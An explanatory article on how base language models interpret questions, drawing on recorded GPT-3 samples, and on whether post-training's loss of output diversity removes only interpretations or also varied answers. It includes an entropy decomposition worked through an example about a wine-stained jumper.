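# How base language models interpret a question, and whether settling on one interpretation loses variety

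## What a base model is, and what further training changes

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as *base models*, which developers train only to predict the continuation of existing text. *Post-training* is all the later training that turns a base model into one that answers questions and carries out requests. The result is a *post-trained model*, which papers also call an "aligned", "chat" or "instruct" model. Post-trained models are far easier to use, but they tend to produce much the same text each time they get the same prompt, while a base model's outputs vary widely. Researchers disagree about how much of value is lost with that variation.

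### Predicting the next token

A language model works on *tokens*, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a syllable or a punctuation mark. To train a base model, developers gather a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Its penalty, or loss, at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss.

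Software generates text by running the trained model in a loop. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats this with the longer text until it draws a token that means "end of text" or reaches a length limit. Each token affects the probabilities of all the later ones, so two samples from the same prompt can end up quite different because of a single early token.

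Two settings control the draw. *Temperature* (T) sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, while at T = 0.6 a token that was five times as likely as another becomes nearly fifteen times as likely. *Top-p* limits the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.95, the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 5% of the probability, are never drawn.

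This procedure computes the loss in the same way on the tokens of a question as on the tokens of an answer, and none of the questions in the training text are marked as addressed to the model. "What is the capital of France?" may appear in a quiz, a language textbook, a forum post or a page of frequently asked questions. In some of these documents an answer follows, and in others a second question or a complaint about the first. To predict well, a model has to spread its probability over these continuations roughly in proportion to how often each kind occurs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) uses this question to illustrate that a base model might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a good continuation by the standard of its training.

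An *interpretation* of a prompt here means the kind of text that a model treats the prompt as beginning, and what it treats as coming next, such as an answer, a thread of replies or more questions. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from the argument that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

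Few recent base models fit the definition perfectly, however. Many developers now add a stage of *midtraining* between the long run over general text (pretraining) and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes this as a shorter phase on more specialised data, which often includes text formatted as instructions with responses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then midtrained on 100 billion. The midtraining mix deliberately included instruction data to prepare the models for post-training. In the models covered by the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), even the markers for chat turns are introduced at midtraining. A midtrained base model has already been trained on many requests followed by answers,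 so it probably treats a question as a request more often than a model trained on raw web text would. Comparisons that start from such a model may therefore understate how much interpretations would vary in a model without midtraining.

### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers continue training the model on prompts paired with good responses. The loss is still next-token prediction, but they mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count. The model therefore practices writing responses but not users' questions. For this stage of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, uses about a million examples, most of them written by other models. The format of the model's output changes quickly. In a training exercise that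 accompanies Lambert's book, a small base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred updates it gives concise answers and stops.

*Preference training* comes next, and it works on whole responses where SFT works token by token. In the version known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank between four and nine at a time. The developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to turn a prompt x and a response y into a single score r(x, y), such that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b equals σ(r_a − r_b). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps a difference of zero to 0.5 and a large positive difference to nearly 1. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its responses score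 higher, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, KL is a measure of how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The reward term in this formula does not favour variety. It is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, and only the penalty counteracts this. For a given prompt, the exact solution multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) sets β at 0.05. A response that scores 0.1 higher than another then gains a factor of e², about 7.4, over it, and a lead of 0.3 gives a factor of about 400. Actual training runs need not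 reach this optimum. But the same calculation applies to two responses that both answer the question, so this stage could narrow the answers as well as remove the quizzes and forum threads.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, solves the same optimisation problem without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It is common in open models because it is simpler and needs less compute.

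The third stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It replaces human preference with an automatic test, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts for this stage, but it has since become a large part of the work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 in the order SFT, preference training, RLVR. All of its intermediate versions are public, and several studies of diversity rely on them. Other developers depart from this order. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which they train several specialised models, sometimes ten or more, and then merge their skills into one.

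### The chat template

All these stages depend on formatting called the *chat template*. A base model gets plain text. For a post-trained model, software wraps each message in special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries that ordinary text does not contain, and labels it with the writer's role. The usual roles are *system* (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), *user* and *assistant*. After the user's last message, the software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates text until it produces the marker that closes the turn.

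The chat template marks where the user's message ends and shows that a reply follows. Next-token prediction on web text doesn't provide this information. After SFT on many examples in this format, the marker for the assistant's turn is a strong cue that an answer comes next.

The chat template also reduces variety, as Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format*. They prompted five post-trained models with either the full template or a bare instruction, leaving the weights unchanged. The bare instruction produced more varied outputs in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. When one Qwen model completed short stories, the average distance in meaning between samples was 0.18 with the template and 0.37 with the bare instruction, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless imitations increased variety only a little, and a layout with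 just the plain words "user" and "assistant" still gave less variety than the instruction alone.

Yun and colleagues conclude that the template suppresses creativity, but their result has another possible explanation. Without the template's markers, a model has less evidence about what kind of text it is in, so some of the extra variety may come from samples that continue the instruction instead of carrying it out. A variety score cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

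### Measuring how much outputs differ

*Output diversity* means how much repeated samples for one prompt differ. Kirk and colleagues draw 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, score each set for diversity and average the scores. They separately measure how alike a model's outputs are across different prompts, which reflects the model's general style more than the variety of its answers to any one question. Studies use several diversity scores, which do not always rise and fall together.

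The simplest measure of diversity is word overlap. A program counts the distinct words and word sequences (up to five tokens long) in a set of samples. It then compares the count with the number expected by chance in that much text, because longer outputs contain more distinct sequences. Many shared phrases indicate low diversity.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much samples differ in meaning. A separate model converts each sample into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of samples, so it is near 0 when the samples mean the same thing and near 1 when they have little in common. A related score uses a classifier to predict whether one sample implies or contradicts another.

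Other studies count meaning clusters, which are groups of samples with roughly the same content. A researcher can assign each sample to a group and count the groups, or use the *Vendi score*, which calculates an effective number of distinct samples from their pairwise similarities. Sixteen identical samples score 1, sixteen wholly unrelated ones score 16, and two unrelated groups of eight identical samples score 2.

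Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is. If outcome i has probability p_i, the entropy in bits is −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, and two raised to that number gives an effective number of outcomes. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits and the effective number to about 1.2, even though all four remain possible. Researchers compute entropy either from next-token probabilities, which requires no sampling, or from labels they attach to finished samples. Yun and colleagues used labels for news topics, travel destinations and books, and divided the entropy by the logarithm of the number of labels. The result cannot exceed 1, yet many of their published values do, so their embedding distances are safer evidence.

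The choice of score can reverse a finding. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models write stories. Between the base model and the finished reasoning model, the word-overlap score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which taken alone would mean much greater diversity, but the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The post-trained model was telling much more similar stories in more varied words. Sampling temperature also affects measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues drew all their samples at 0.6 to keep the comparison controlled, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and a lower temperature will generally make a base model look less varied than it is at its recommended setting.

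### The dispute

Karouzos and colleagues found that, averaged over fifteen tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the reasoning version and 0.11 for the ordinary assistant, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs to about 1.8. This kind of fall from a base model to its post-trained version is called *diversity collapse*. Researchers disagree about what kind of variety is lost. Some of the base model's variety is *spread over interpretations*, as when one sample answers the question, another turns it into a quiz, and a third writes the forum thread beneath it. Some is *spread within an interpretation*, as when samples all try to answer but give different answers. The scores above don't distinguish the two, because two unlike answers can be far apart in embedding space, just as a quiz and an answer can. One side holds that the loss is mostly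 of interpretations, and that a model which no longer replies to a question with a quiz is following the instruction. The other side holds that there are also fewer distinct answers, which matters to anyone who wants sixteen ideas or a fair sample of opinions. The two kinds of variety can be separated in theory, but the clearest practical test is a request that leaves no doubt about what the user wants. If the loss is of interpretations, post-training should remove hardly any variety on such a request.

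## Recorded samples of what base models write after a question

The claim that post-training mostly removes interpretations depends on base models starting with many, and the clearest evidence for that is the text they write. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model from 2020 that OpenAI later turned into InstructGPT, is a useful source because its training text predates the spread of chatbot transcripts across the web and OpenAI published some of its raw outputs. Ouyang and colleagues printed GPT-3's output next to InstructGPT's for twelve prompts, and OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT added a thirteenth.

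Five of the thirteen GPT-3 outputs are more requests of the same kind. One is a set of quiz options, one is an invented question-and-answer exchange, and one is a forum reply that turns into an article. Two continue a text from the prompt. The remaining three are straightforward answers.

### More requests of the same kind

The best-known sample comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT. The prompt asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. InstructGPT wrote one sentence about people going to the moon, taking pictures and sending them back to earth. GPT-3 wrote four new requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. All four were for a six-year-old, and one kept the limit of a few sentences. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment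 Problem"*, reports that Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, said users might well run into the same pattern.

This is a reasonable prediction of what comes next in a document. Someone who makes the request aloud gets an explanation, but people rarely write down the request and the explanation together. In writing, the sentence more likely belongs to a list of exercises for trainee teachers or a page of essay topics, where the next line is another exercise or topic.

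In the samples in Ouyang and colleagues' paper, GPT-3 also continued requests as lists, though of different kinds. After a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments in French. One was about a child who ends up inside a story of the gods, and another was about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time, so the continuation kept the theme of the request as well as its form. The same request in Swedish led to something more like a school worksheet. The first line is an instruction to write about how the frog settles into life in ancient Greece, and the lines after it are about the pupil's own regrets, future wife and preferred name.

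Another prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 responded with three looser definitions, each followed by the same instruction, as in a vocabulary drill. When the prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the output began with a stray quotation mark. Four more questions followed, each in quotation marks, about getting out of paying for a car, getting away with murder, winning back an ex-girlfriend and making a wife interested again. The stray mark seems to close a quotation around the user's question. If so, GPT-3 treated the question as the first item in a list of things people ask, perhaps in an article about search queries, which would not answer them.

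In *State of GPT*, a talk at a Microsoft developer conference, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) presented this behaviour as typical. He said that base models only complete internet documents, rather than answering questions, and often respond to a question with more questions. Later in the talk he treated this habit as a strength, saying that a base model can do better than a fine-tuned one when a user has several examples of something and wants more, because fine-tuning lowers the entropy of the output. GPT-3's response to the moon-landing prompt, for instance, would have been useful to a teacher who wanted more topics to explain to six-year-olds.

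### Quizzes, forum replies and unfinished documents

The InstructGPT paper includes a question about the purpose of the list C in a short program, which is pasted below the question. GPT-3 wrote four possible answers, labelled A to D, that the list stores the value of C[0], C[1], C[i] or C[i − 1]. The sample ends without choosing one. A question about "the code below" sounds like a programming exam, where answer options usually come next. None of the four is a good answer, since the list holds binomial coefficients, as InstructGPT explained.

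When given a nonsense question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote a mock interview. It first wrote a different question, about what one can learn from socks, and answered it like a spiritual teacher. It then continued the exchange with the labels "Q:" and "A:", ending with the flavour of smelly feet. The question's false premise probably made parody a likely continuation.

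The sample closest to a forum thread came from a prompt that begins with "ELI5" (short for "explain like I'm five", and also the name of a Reddit forum) and asks what causes the lump people feel in their chest when they are anxious. GPT-3 started with "ANSWER:" and a promise to be full and complete, as a forum user might. A few sentences later, it calls the text an article, then adds a subheading and a list of causes of stress. A single phrase like "this article" can move a sample from one kind of document to another, so researchers who sort samples by type have to decide how to handle outputs that change type partway through.

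In two of the prompts, the instruction came first and the material it applied to came last, so the text ended in the middle of the material. One prompt was a request for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, followed by the recipe, which ended with sprinkling on the cheese. GPT-3 wrote the next step, baking the dish uncovered at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT wrote almost the same step before it started on the shopping list, so post-training had not entirely removed the tendency to finish the document. The other prompt was a request for two bullet points about the job market, followed by a news report. GPT-3 continued the report with more unemployment figures and a quotation from an economist not mentioned in the original passage.

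None of the thirteen samples turns into page markup or tables of data, although raw web pages contain a lot of both. Filtering probably explains part of this. Karpathy's *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a later video lecture, describes how the makers of FineWeb, a large public dataset for pretraining, extract the readable text from each page and discard the markup, styling and navigation menus. A model trained mostly on such text is unlikely to predict markup after an ordinary question.

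### Real answers

GPT-3 did sometimes answer. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it responded that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Next-token prediction favors true answers only where they are more common in the training text. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of that model, describes a training corpus that contains correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, and both weak and strong reasoning. So even when a base model interprets a question as one to answer, it can give many different answers, some of them wrong.

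The other two answers came after prompts that ended with a place for an answer. One prompt contained a program that finds prime numbers, followed by the word "Description:". GPT-3 identified the program as the classic prime sieve and explained it step by step under the heading "Solution:". The other prompt was a news story about the death of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, followed by three numbered questions. GPT-3 wrote three numbered answers. The format was right, but the first answer wrongly named the chief justice as the person who announced her death, when the story attributed the announcement to the Supreme Court. The zucchini recipe, by contrast, ended with a cooking step, and the model continued the recipe.

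### How layout changes the continuation

The form of the prompt therefore guides a base model in much the way an instruction guides an assistant. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-4 that the base version "requires prompt engineering to even know that it should answer the questions". The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the outside experts who tested the model for risks found the base version so difficult to use that OpenAI left it out of its comparison.

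Karpathy's video lecture shows how layout affects Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. In the LessWrong discussion *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (rpglover64, 2023), a commenter called Jozdien posted a similar demonstration with GPT-3.

| Layout of the prompt | Base model | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question, "What is 2+2?" | Llama 3.1 | More text, sometimes philosophical, without the answer |
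| A question after "Q:", with "A:" below it | GPT-3 | An answer, then repetition and new questions |
| The title of a list, "Here's my top 10 list of landmarks to see in Paris:" | Llama 3.1 | The list |
| The first sentence of Wikipedia's article on zebras | Llama 3.1 | Long stretches of the article, word for word |
| Ten English words with Korean translations, then an English word alone | Llama 3.1 | A continuation of the pattern |
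| An imitation of a chat between a human and an AI assistant, ending in a question | Llama 3.1 | A reply in the assistant's role |

The "Q:" and "A:" labels determine that an answer comes next, but they don't indicate that there is only one question. A page with one labelled question usually has several, so GPT-3 wrote more of them. Jozdien argued that the base model could already follow instructions, and that fine-tuning had mainly made this ability accessible without the labels and taught the model where to stop.

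People who used GPT-3 adapted their prompts to it. Ouyang and colleagues also evaluated their models on prompts that customers had submitted to GPT-3 models, and they describe these prompts as designed for GPT-3 and generally not in the style of instructions. Researchers also adapt their prompts when they test base models. To get a summary in their benchmark tests, Ouyang and colleagues put "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary, after an article. Their prompt for a test of which person a pronoun refers to has the title "Final Exam with Answer Key" and ends with "Answer:". An answer key has to contain answers, so the title rules out a continuation made up only of more questions, which a bare question would allow.

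The software in these tests also cut each output at the first line break, so if GPT-3 answered and then invented another question on the next line, the score reflected only the answer. Benchmark results for base models are therefore weak evidence about how the models treat an ordinary question, because the prompt layout and the cut prevented or removed most other continuations.

A fixed layout does not remove all the variety, however. Karpathy prompted Llama 3.1 with text about the 2024 American presidential election, which took place after its training data ended. In one sample, Donald Trump's running mate was Mike Pence and his opponent was Hillary Clinton. In another, his running mate was Ron DeSantis and his opponents were Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Both samples continue an account of the election but give different wrong details, so they vary within a single interpretation.

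Stronger base models may depend even more on details of the prompt. In *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, another LessWrong discussion, a user called janus, who had research access to the base version of GPT-4, reported that it was more sensitive to small changes in the prompt than earlier base models. Once the prompt seemed to imply something, the model formed what janus described as a stubborn interpretation specific to that context, which was hard to change with a little contrary evidence. Prompts containing text from a post-trained model, or from an unimaginative person, often made the base model's output repetitive. In reply, gwern suggested that a model with more and better training data would infer more from any prompt.

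If that is right, a highly capable base model could have less spread over interpretations than GPT-3 for the same prompt, leaving less for post-training to remove. The only evidence is one user's impressions, though, and readers could not check the outputs because OpenAI had not yet given janus permission to share them.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

Most current base models were trained on different data from GPT-3. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's davinci-002 as its main example of a base model because that model's training data is relatively free of other language models' outputs. The paper could not rule out such outputs in the training data of more recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. Midtraining on instruction data, as with Olmo 3, exposes a base model to similar text more deliberately. It is unclear how much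 either raises the chance of a direct answer, and Karpathy's "2+2" example shows that a base model from 2024 could still fail to answer a simple sum.

In January 2026 the developer Arcee AI released two base models that could help to settle this. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, both come from the same training run of a model with about 400 billion parameters. Trinity-Large-Base is the final version, trained on 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a checkpoint saved after 10 trillion tokens, before Arcee had added any instruction data. The company claims that most models released as "base" have been trained on some instruction data, and its page for the early version, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, presents it as a way to study what a large model learns from pretraining data alone.

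Someone could give both models the same few hundred bare questions and count how often each one answers. But a difference in the counts could not be attributed to the instruction data alone. The finished model has trained on 7 trillion more tokens and gone through learning-rate annealing, in which developers gradually reduce the size of each change to the weights. Either could affect how often it answers.

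TrueBase was not trained only on human writing either. Arcee's data partner produced more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full dataset by rephrasing existing material. The later phases of training contained only 7 trillion tokens, so if the run used all of the synthetic text, at least a trillion tokens of it went into TrueBase. Rephrased web pages are not instructions with responses, but they may be tidier and more explanatory than the pages GPT-3 was trained on.

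Arcee has published no sample answers on TrueBase's page, and the model's benchmark scores don't measure how often it responds to an ordinary question with an answer. Fourteen of the sixteen scores come from prompts with three to eight worked examples, which show the model what kind of text to write. The other two come from a multiple-choice science test and a programming test.

Other recent work on base models also avoids the question, usually for good practical reasons. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares the two kinds of model on mathematics and other problems. For the base models, the researchers drew 20 samples per problem and used a small second model to find the final answer in each. They scored the results with Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of K samples is correct. With K = 20, a base model that solved the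 problem once and wrote quizzes in the other 19 samples would get full credit. Pass@K is a fair way to measure ability, but it doesn't show what the model wrote in the other samples.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests where an assistant's replies come from, using the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The researchers extracted a direction in the post-trained models' internal activity that corresponds to behaving as an assistant. They then pushed the base models along that direction while the models completed the opening of a text in which an unspecified speaker describes themself. The completions shifted towards helpful kinds of people, and fewer of them mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the assistant mostly inherits from helpful human characters the base model had already learned, and that additions such as being an AI come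 later. This fits with GPT-3's occasional answers, where the helpful reply was one of the base model's many continuations before post-training.

### From examples to frequencies

Samples such as these show that base models do continue a question as a list, a quiz, an interview or an article, but they are much less informative about how often this happens. OpenAI printed them to show how InstructGPT differed from GPT-3, and the contrast is more striking where GPT-3 responds badly. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose five of the paper's twelve prompts from a set of fifteen to show a range of tasks. They also sampled GPT-3 at a lower temperature than InstructGPT, because GPT-3 performed poorly at high temperatures, and that would make its less likely continuations even rarer.

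A more serious limitation for the dispute about lost variety is that each prompt has only one printed output, and only repeated samples can show whether the model interprets the same prompt in different ways. The thirteen outputs show that GPT-3 treats different prompts differently, but it could do that while treating each prompt the same way every time. For example, it might continue the moon-landing prompt with more exercises in 95 samples out of 100. Post-training would then replace one dominant interpretation with another, and little of the variety it removed would have come from differences in interpretation.

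Ouyang and colleagues came close to counting how often a base model does something other than answer. Their labellers recorded whether each output attempted the correct instruction, and GPT-3 failed to do so more often than InstructGPT. However, the ratings don't show whether a failed output was a quiz, a continued recipe or a misreading of the question. The labellers also judged whether each output was appropriate for a customer assistant. GPT-3 scored 0.81 and InstructGPT 0.90, but a polite list of further exercises could presumably pass too.

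In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, rpglover64 proposed a more direct experiment. A researcher would fine-tune a base model to follow instructions, save copies along the way, and give each copy at least 100 new instructions to see how often it completed the text and how often it followed the instruction. The thread contains no results. To measure the spread over interpretations, the researcher would also have to draw many samples for each instruction and record what kind of document each sample continued.

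## A theory that separates the choice of interpretation from the variety of answers

In that experiment, labelling a hundred samples for one instruction as answers, lists, threads or quizzes would show how often the model answers. To find out how much of the variety comes from differing interpretations and how much from differences among samples with the same interpretation, the researcher would also need a formula that connects the two.

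### The output as a mixture

Let x be the prompt, y an output and z an interpretation. The probability of an output is a sum over the interpretations under which the model could have written it:

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) · P(y|z,x)

P(z|x) is the probability of an interpretation given the prompt, for example a 25% chance that the question opens a forum thread. P(y|z,x) is the probability of an output under that interpretation, such as the chance of one particular thread among all those that could follow. Statisticians call a distribution of this form a *mixture*.

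Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the same formula to study ambiguous prompts. They note that it can describe any distribution of outputs, because one can always group every output under a single interpretation. The formula therefore doesn't imply that a model picks an interpretation in a separate step. A base model only predicts tokens, and each token it draws makes some interpretations more likely than others. Suppose that the text has a 25% chance of being a list of questions, and that such lists open with a question word 80% of the time, while other kinds of text do so 5% of the time. If the first word is "How" or "What", Bayes' rule raises the chance of a list to 84%. A few more tokens will often settle the interpretation, though GPT-3's "ELI5" sample, which turned from a forum reply into an article, suggests that it can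 still change later.

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post, janus describes base models as simulators. A prompt leaves most facts about its setting open, such as who wrote it, why, and what happened before. Each sample fills these in, so two samples from one prompt can imply different pasts as well as different futures. In a closely related account, the model infers which document or author it is dealing with and continues accordingly. On either account, z includes the writer's character, knowledge and purpose as well as the format.

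The model's probabilities for these hidden facts probably don't match the training text exactly. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares the entropy of models' outputs, given the input, with that of their training data. In three model families with public training data (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo), the outputs consistently had lower entropy. Pythia and GPT-Neo are base models, so some variety seems to be lost before post-training. The comparison covers only total entropy, so the missing variety could be rare kinds of document or rare content within common ones.

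### Splitting the entropy

The probability of drawing interpretation z and output y together is P(z|x) · P(y|z,x). Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the entropy of the pair is

H(Y,Z|x) = H(Z|x) + H(Y|Z,x).

The capital letters stand for random draws, and x is a prompt that stays the same throughout. One can also start with the output and then ask which interpretation it came from, which gives

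H(Y,Z|x) = H(Y|x) + H(Z|Y,x).

Setting the two equal and solving for the entropy of the output gives

H(Y|x) = I(Y;Z|x) + H(Y|Z,x), where I(Y;Z|x) = H(Z|x) − H(Z|Y,x).

The term on the left, H(Y|x), is the total entropy of the model's outputs for this prompt.

I(Y;Z|x) is the *mutual information* between output and interpretation, the number of bits a reader learns about the interpretation from the output. It measures the spread over interpretations. The mutual information equals H(Z|x), the full entropy of the choice, if every output reveals its interpretation. It is smaller if the same text could come from two interpretations, as when a one-line answer could also be the first reply in a thread.

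H(Y|Z,x) measures how much answers vary within an interpretation. It is the average entropy of the answers under each interpretation, weighted by the interpretation's probability.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) uses the same chain rule to divide the entropy of a model's outputs into information about the user's intent, extra information about how the user worded the request, and an unpredictable remainder. That split concerns variation between prompts, whereas the one above holds the prompt fixed. Both are hard to apply to free text because almost every output is unique. The paper proposes either extracting category labels from the outputs or working with embeddings.

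### A stained jumper

Suppose someone gives a base model the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" The model takes it as a request with probability 0.4, as the start of a forum thread with probability 0.25, as the first of a list of questions with probability 0.25, and as a quiz question with probability 0.1. Within each interpretation, the possible outputs are equally likely. There are four answers to the request, each recommending a different method (2 bits of entropy), eight threads (3 bits), sixteen lists (4 bits) and four quizzes (2 bits). No output could come from two interpretations, and two answers that recommend the same method in different words count as one output.

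The entropy of the choice of interpretation is

−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.86 bits,

and the average entropy within an interpretation is

0.4 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.75 bits.

The total is 4.61 bits, or about 24 effective outputs.

Now compare two post-trained models that always answer the question. Model A still recommends each of the four methods equally often. Model B recommends one method 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other three. The last column of the table gives the average number of different methods a user would see in 16 samples.

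| Model | Total entropy | Effective outputs | Entropy among answers | Methods seen in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.61 bits | 24 | 2 bits | 3.3 |
| Model A | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits | 4.0 |
| Model B | 0.63 bits | 1.5 | 0.63 bits | 2.3 |

Both post-trained models show diversity collapse, but only Model B has lost answers. Model A is a more useful source of ideas than even the base model, because none of its samples are quizzes or threads, while 16 samples from the base model include only about six answers.

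H(Y|Z,x) can fall even when the model has lost no answers. In the example, it falls from 2.75 to 2 bits in Model A, whose answers haven't changed, because the base model's average included the more varied lists and threads. A fair comparison uses the entropy among answers before and after post-training, leaving out every base-model sample that isn't an answer.

The other mistake is to overlook a large loss of methods because the loss of interpretations is larger. Model B's entropy is 3.98 bits lower than the base model's. Always answering accounts for 2.61 of those bits, and favouring one method accounts for the other 1.37. About two thirds of the loss therefore comes from no longer writing threads, lists and quizzes, so it is true that Model B lost mostly interpretations. But the effective number of methods also fell from 4 to 1.5, which matters to anyone who wants varied answers.

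### Where one interpretation ends and another begins

These numbers depend on what counts as a separate interpretation. Suppose two of the four methods come from answers in the voice of a professional cleaner, and the other two from answers in the voice of a columnist who likes home remedies. If a researcher treats the voices as separate interpretations with probability 0.2 each, the spread over interpretations rises from 1.86 to 2.26 bits and the spread within them falls from 2.75 to 2.35 bits. The samples and the total of 4.61 bits stay the same.

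If interpretations are defined narrowly enough, every output has its own, and all the variety is between interpretations. Two researchers could then agree about every sample and still disagree about whether post-training removed interpretations or answers. The claim that it removes mostly interpretations can be tested only if researchers choose the set of interpretations before looking at the results. The claim is appealing because people who ask a question presumably don't want a quiz, so the most suitable set is one of kinds of text, such as answer, thread, list and quiz.

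Wording creates a similar problem within an interpretation. If each of the four methods has eight equally likely phrasings, the entropy among answers is 5 bits rather than 2. A post-trained model that used one phrasing for each method would lose 3 bits of entropy but still suggest all four methods.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied how this affects a model's apparent knowledge. The title refers to different strings for the same answer sharing a limited amount of probability. One example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a language model assigns probability to every possible string, and much of it goes to "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which aren't among the options. A sensible answer with many common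 synonyms can therefore score lower than a poor answer with few. In another example, GPT-3 correctly picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" if "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A."

The proposed remedy is to divide the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a short generic lead-in, such as "? the answer is:". The ratio measures how much the question raises the chance of that string, so a rare string isn't penalised for being rare. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on a test of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but on the easier part of another science test, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%.

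An interpretation's probability is also divided among the strings that express it. In the jumper example, each of the four quizzes has a probability of 0.025, and each of the sixteen lists about 0.016. A search for the most probable outputs would rank every quiz above every list, even though the model writes a list two and a half times as often as a quiz. To estimate how likely an interpretation is, researchers have to add up the probabilities of all its outputs or count how often it appears in a large number of samples.

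### The argument that nothing of value is lost

The case for treating diversity collapse as harmless has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who asks a question has one interpretation of it in mind.
2. Outputs that follow any other interpretation are not answers to the question.
3. An assistant should do what the person asked.
4. So an assistant that stops producing those outputs is following the instruction, and the user loses nothing.

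The conclusion applies only to outputs that follow other interpretations. Showing that diversity collapse as a whole is mostly harmless also requires evidence that post-training leaves the variety of answers mostly intact, which does not follow from the formula.

The idea that the person has one interpretation in mind is hard to deny for the jumper question, but less certain for a request that could mean two things. Hiremath and Hiremath argue that when a prompt has several valid interpretations, the correct distribution of outputs is a mixture covering all of them. They call it *ambiguity collapse* when a model gives a single confident response to such a prompt, and they count this as a form of miscalibration, in which the model expresses more certainty than it should.

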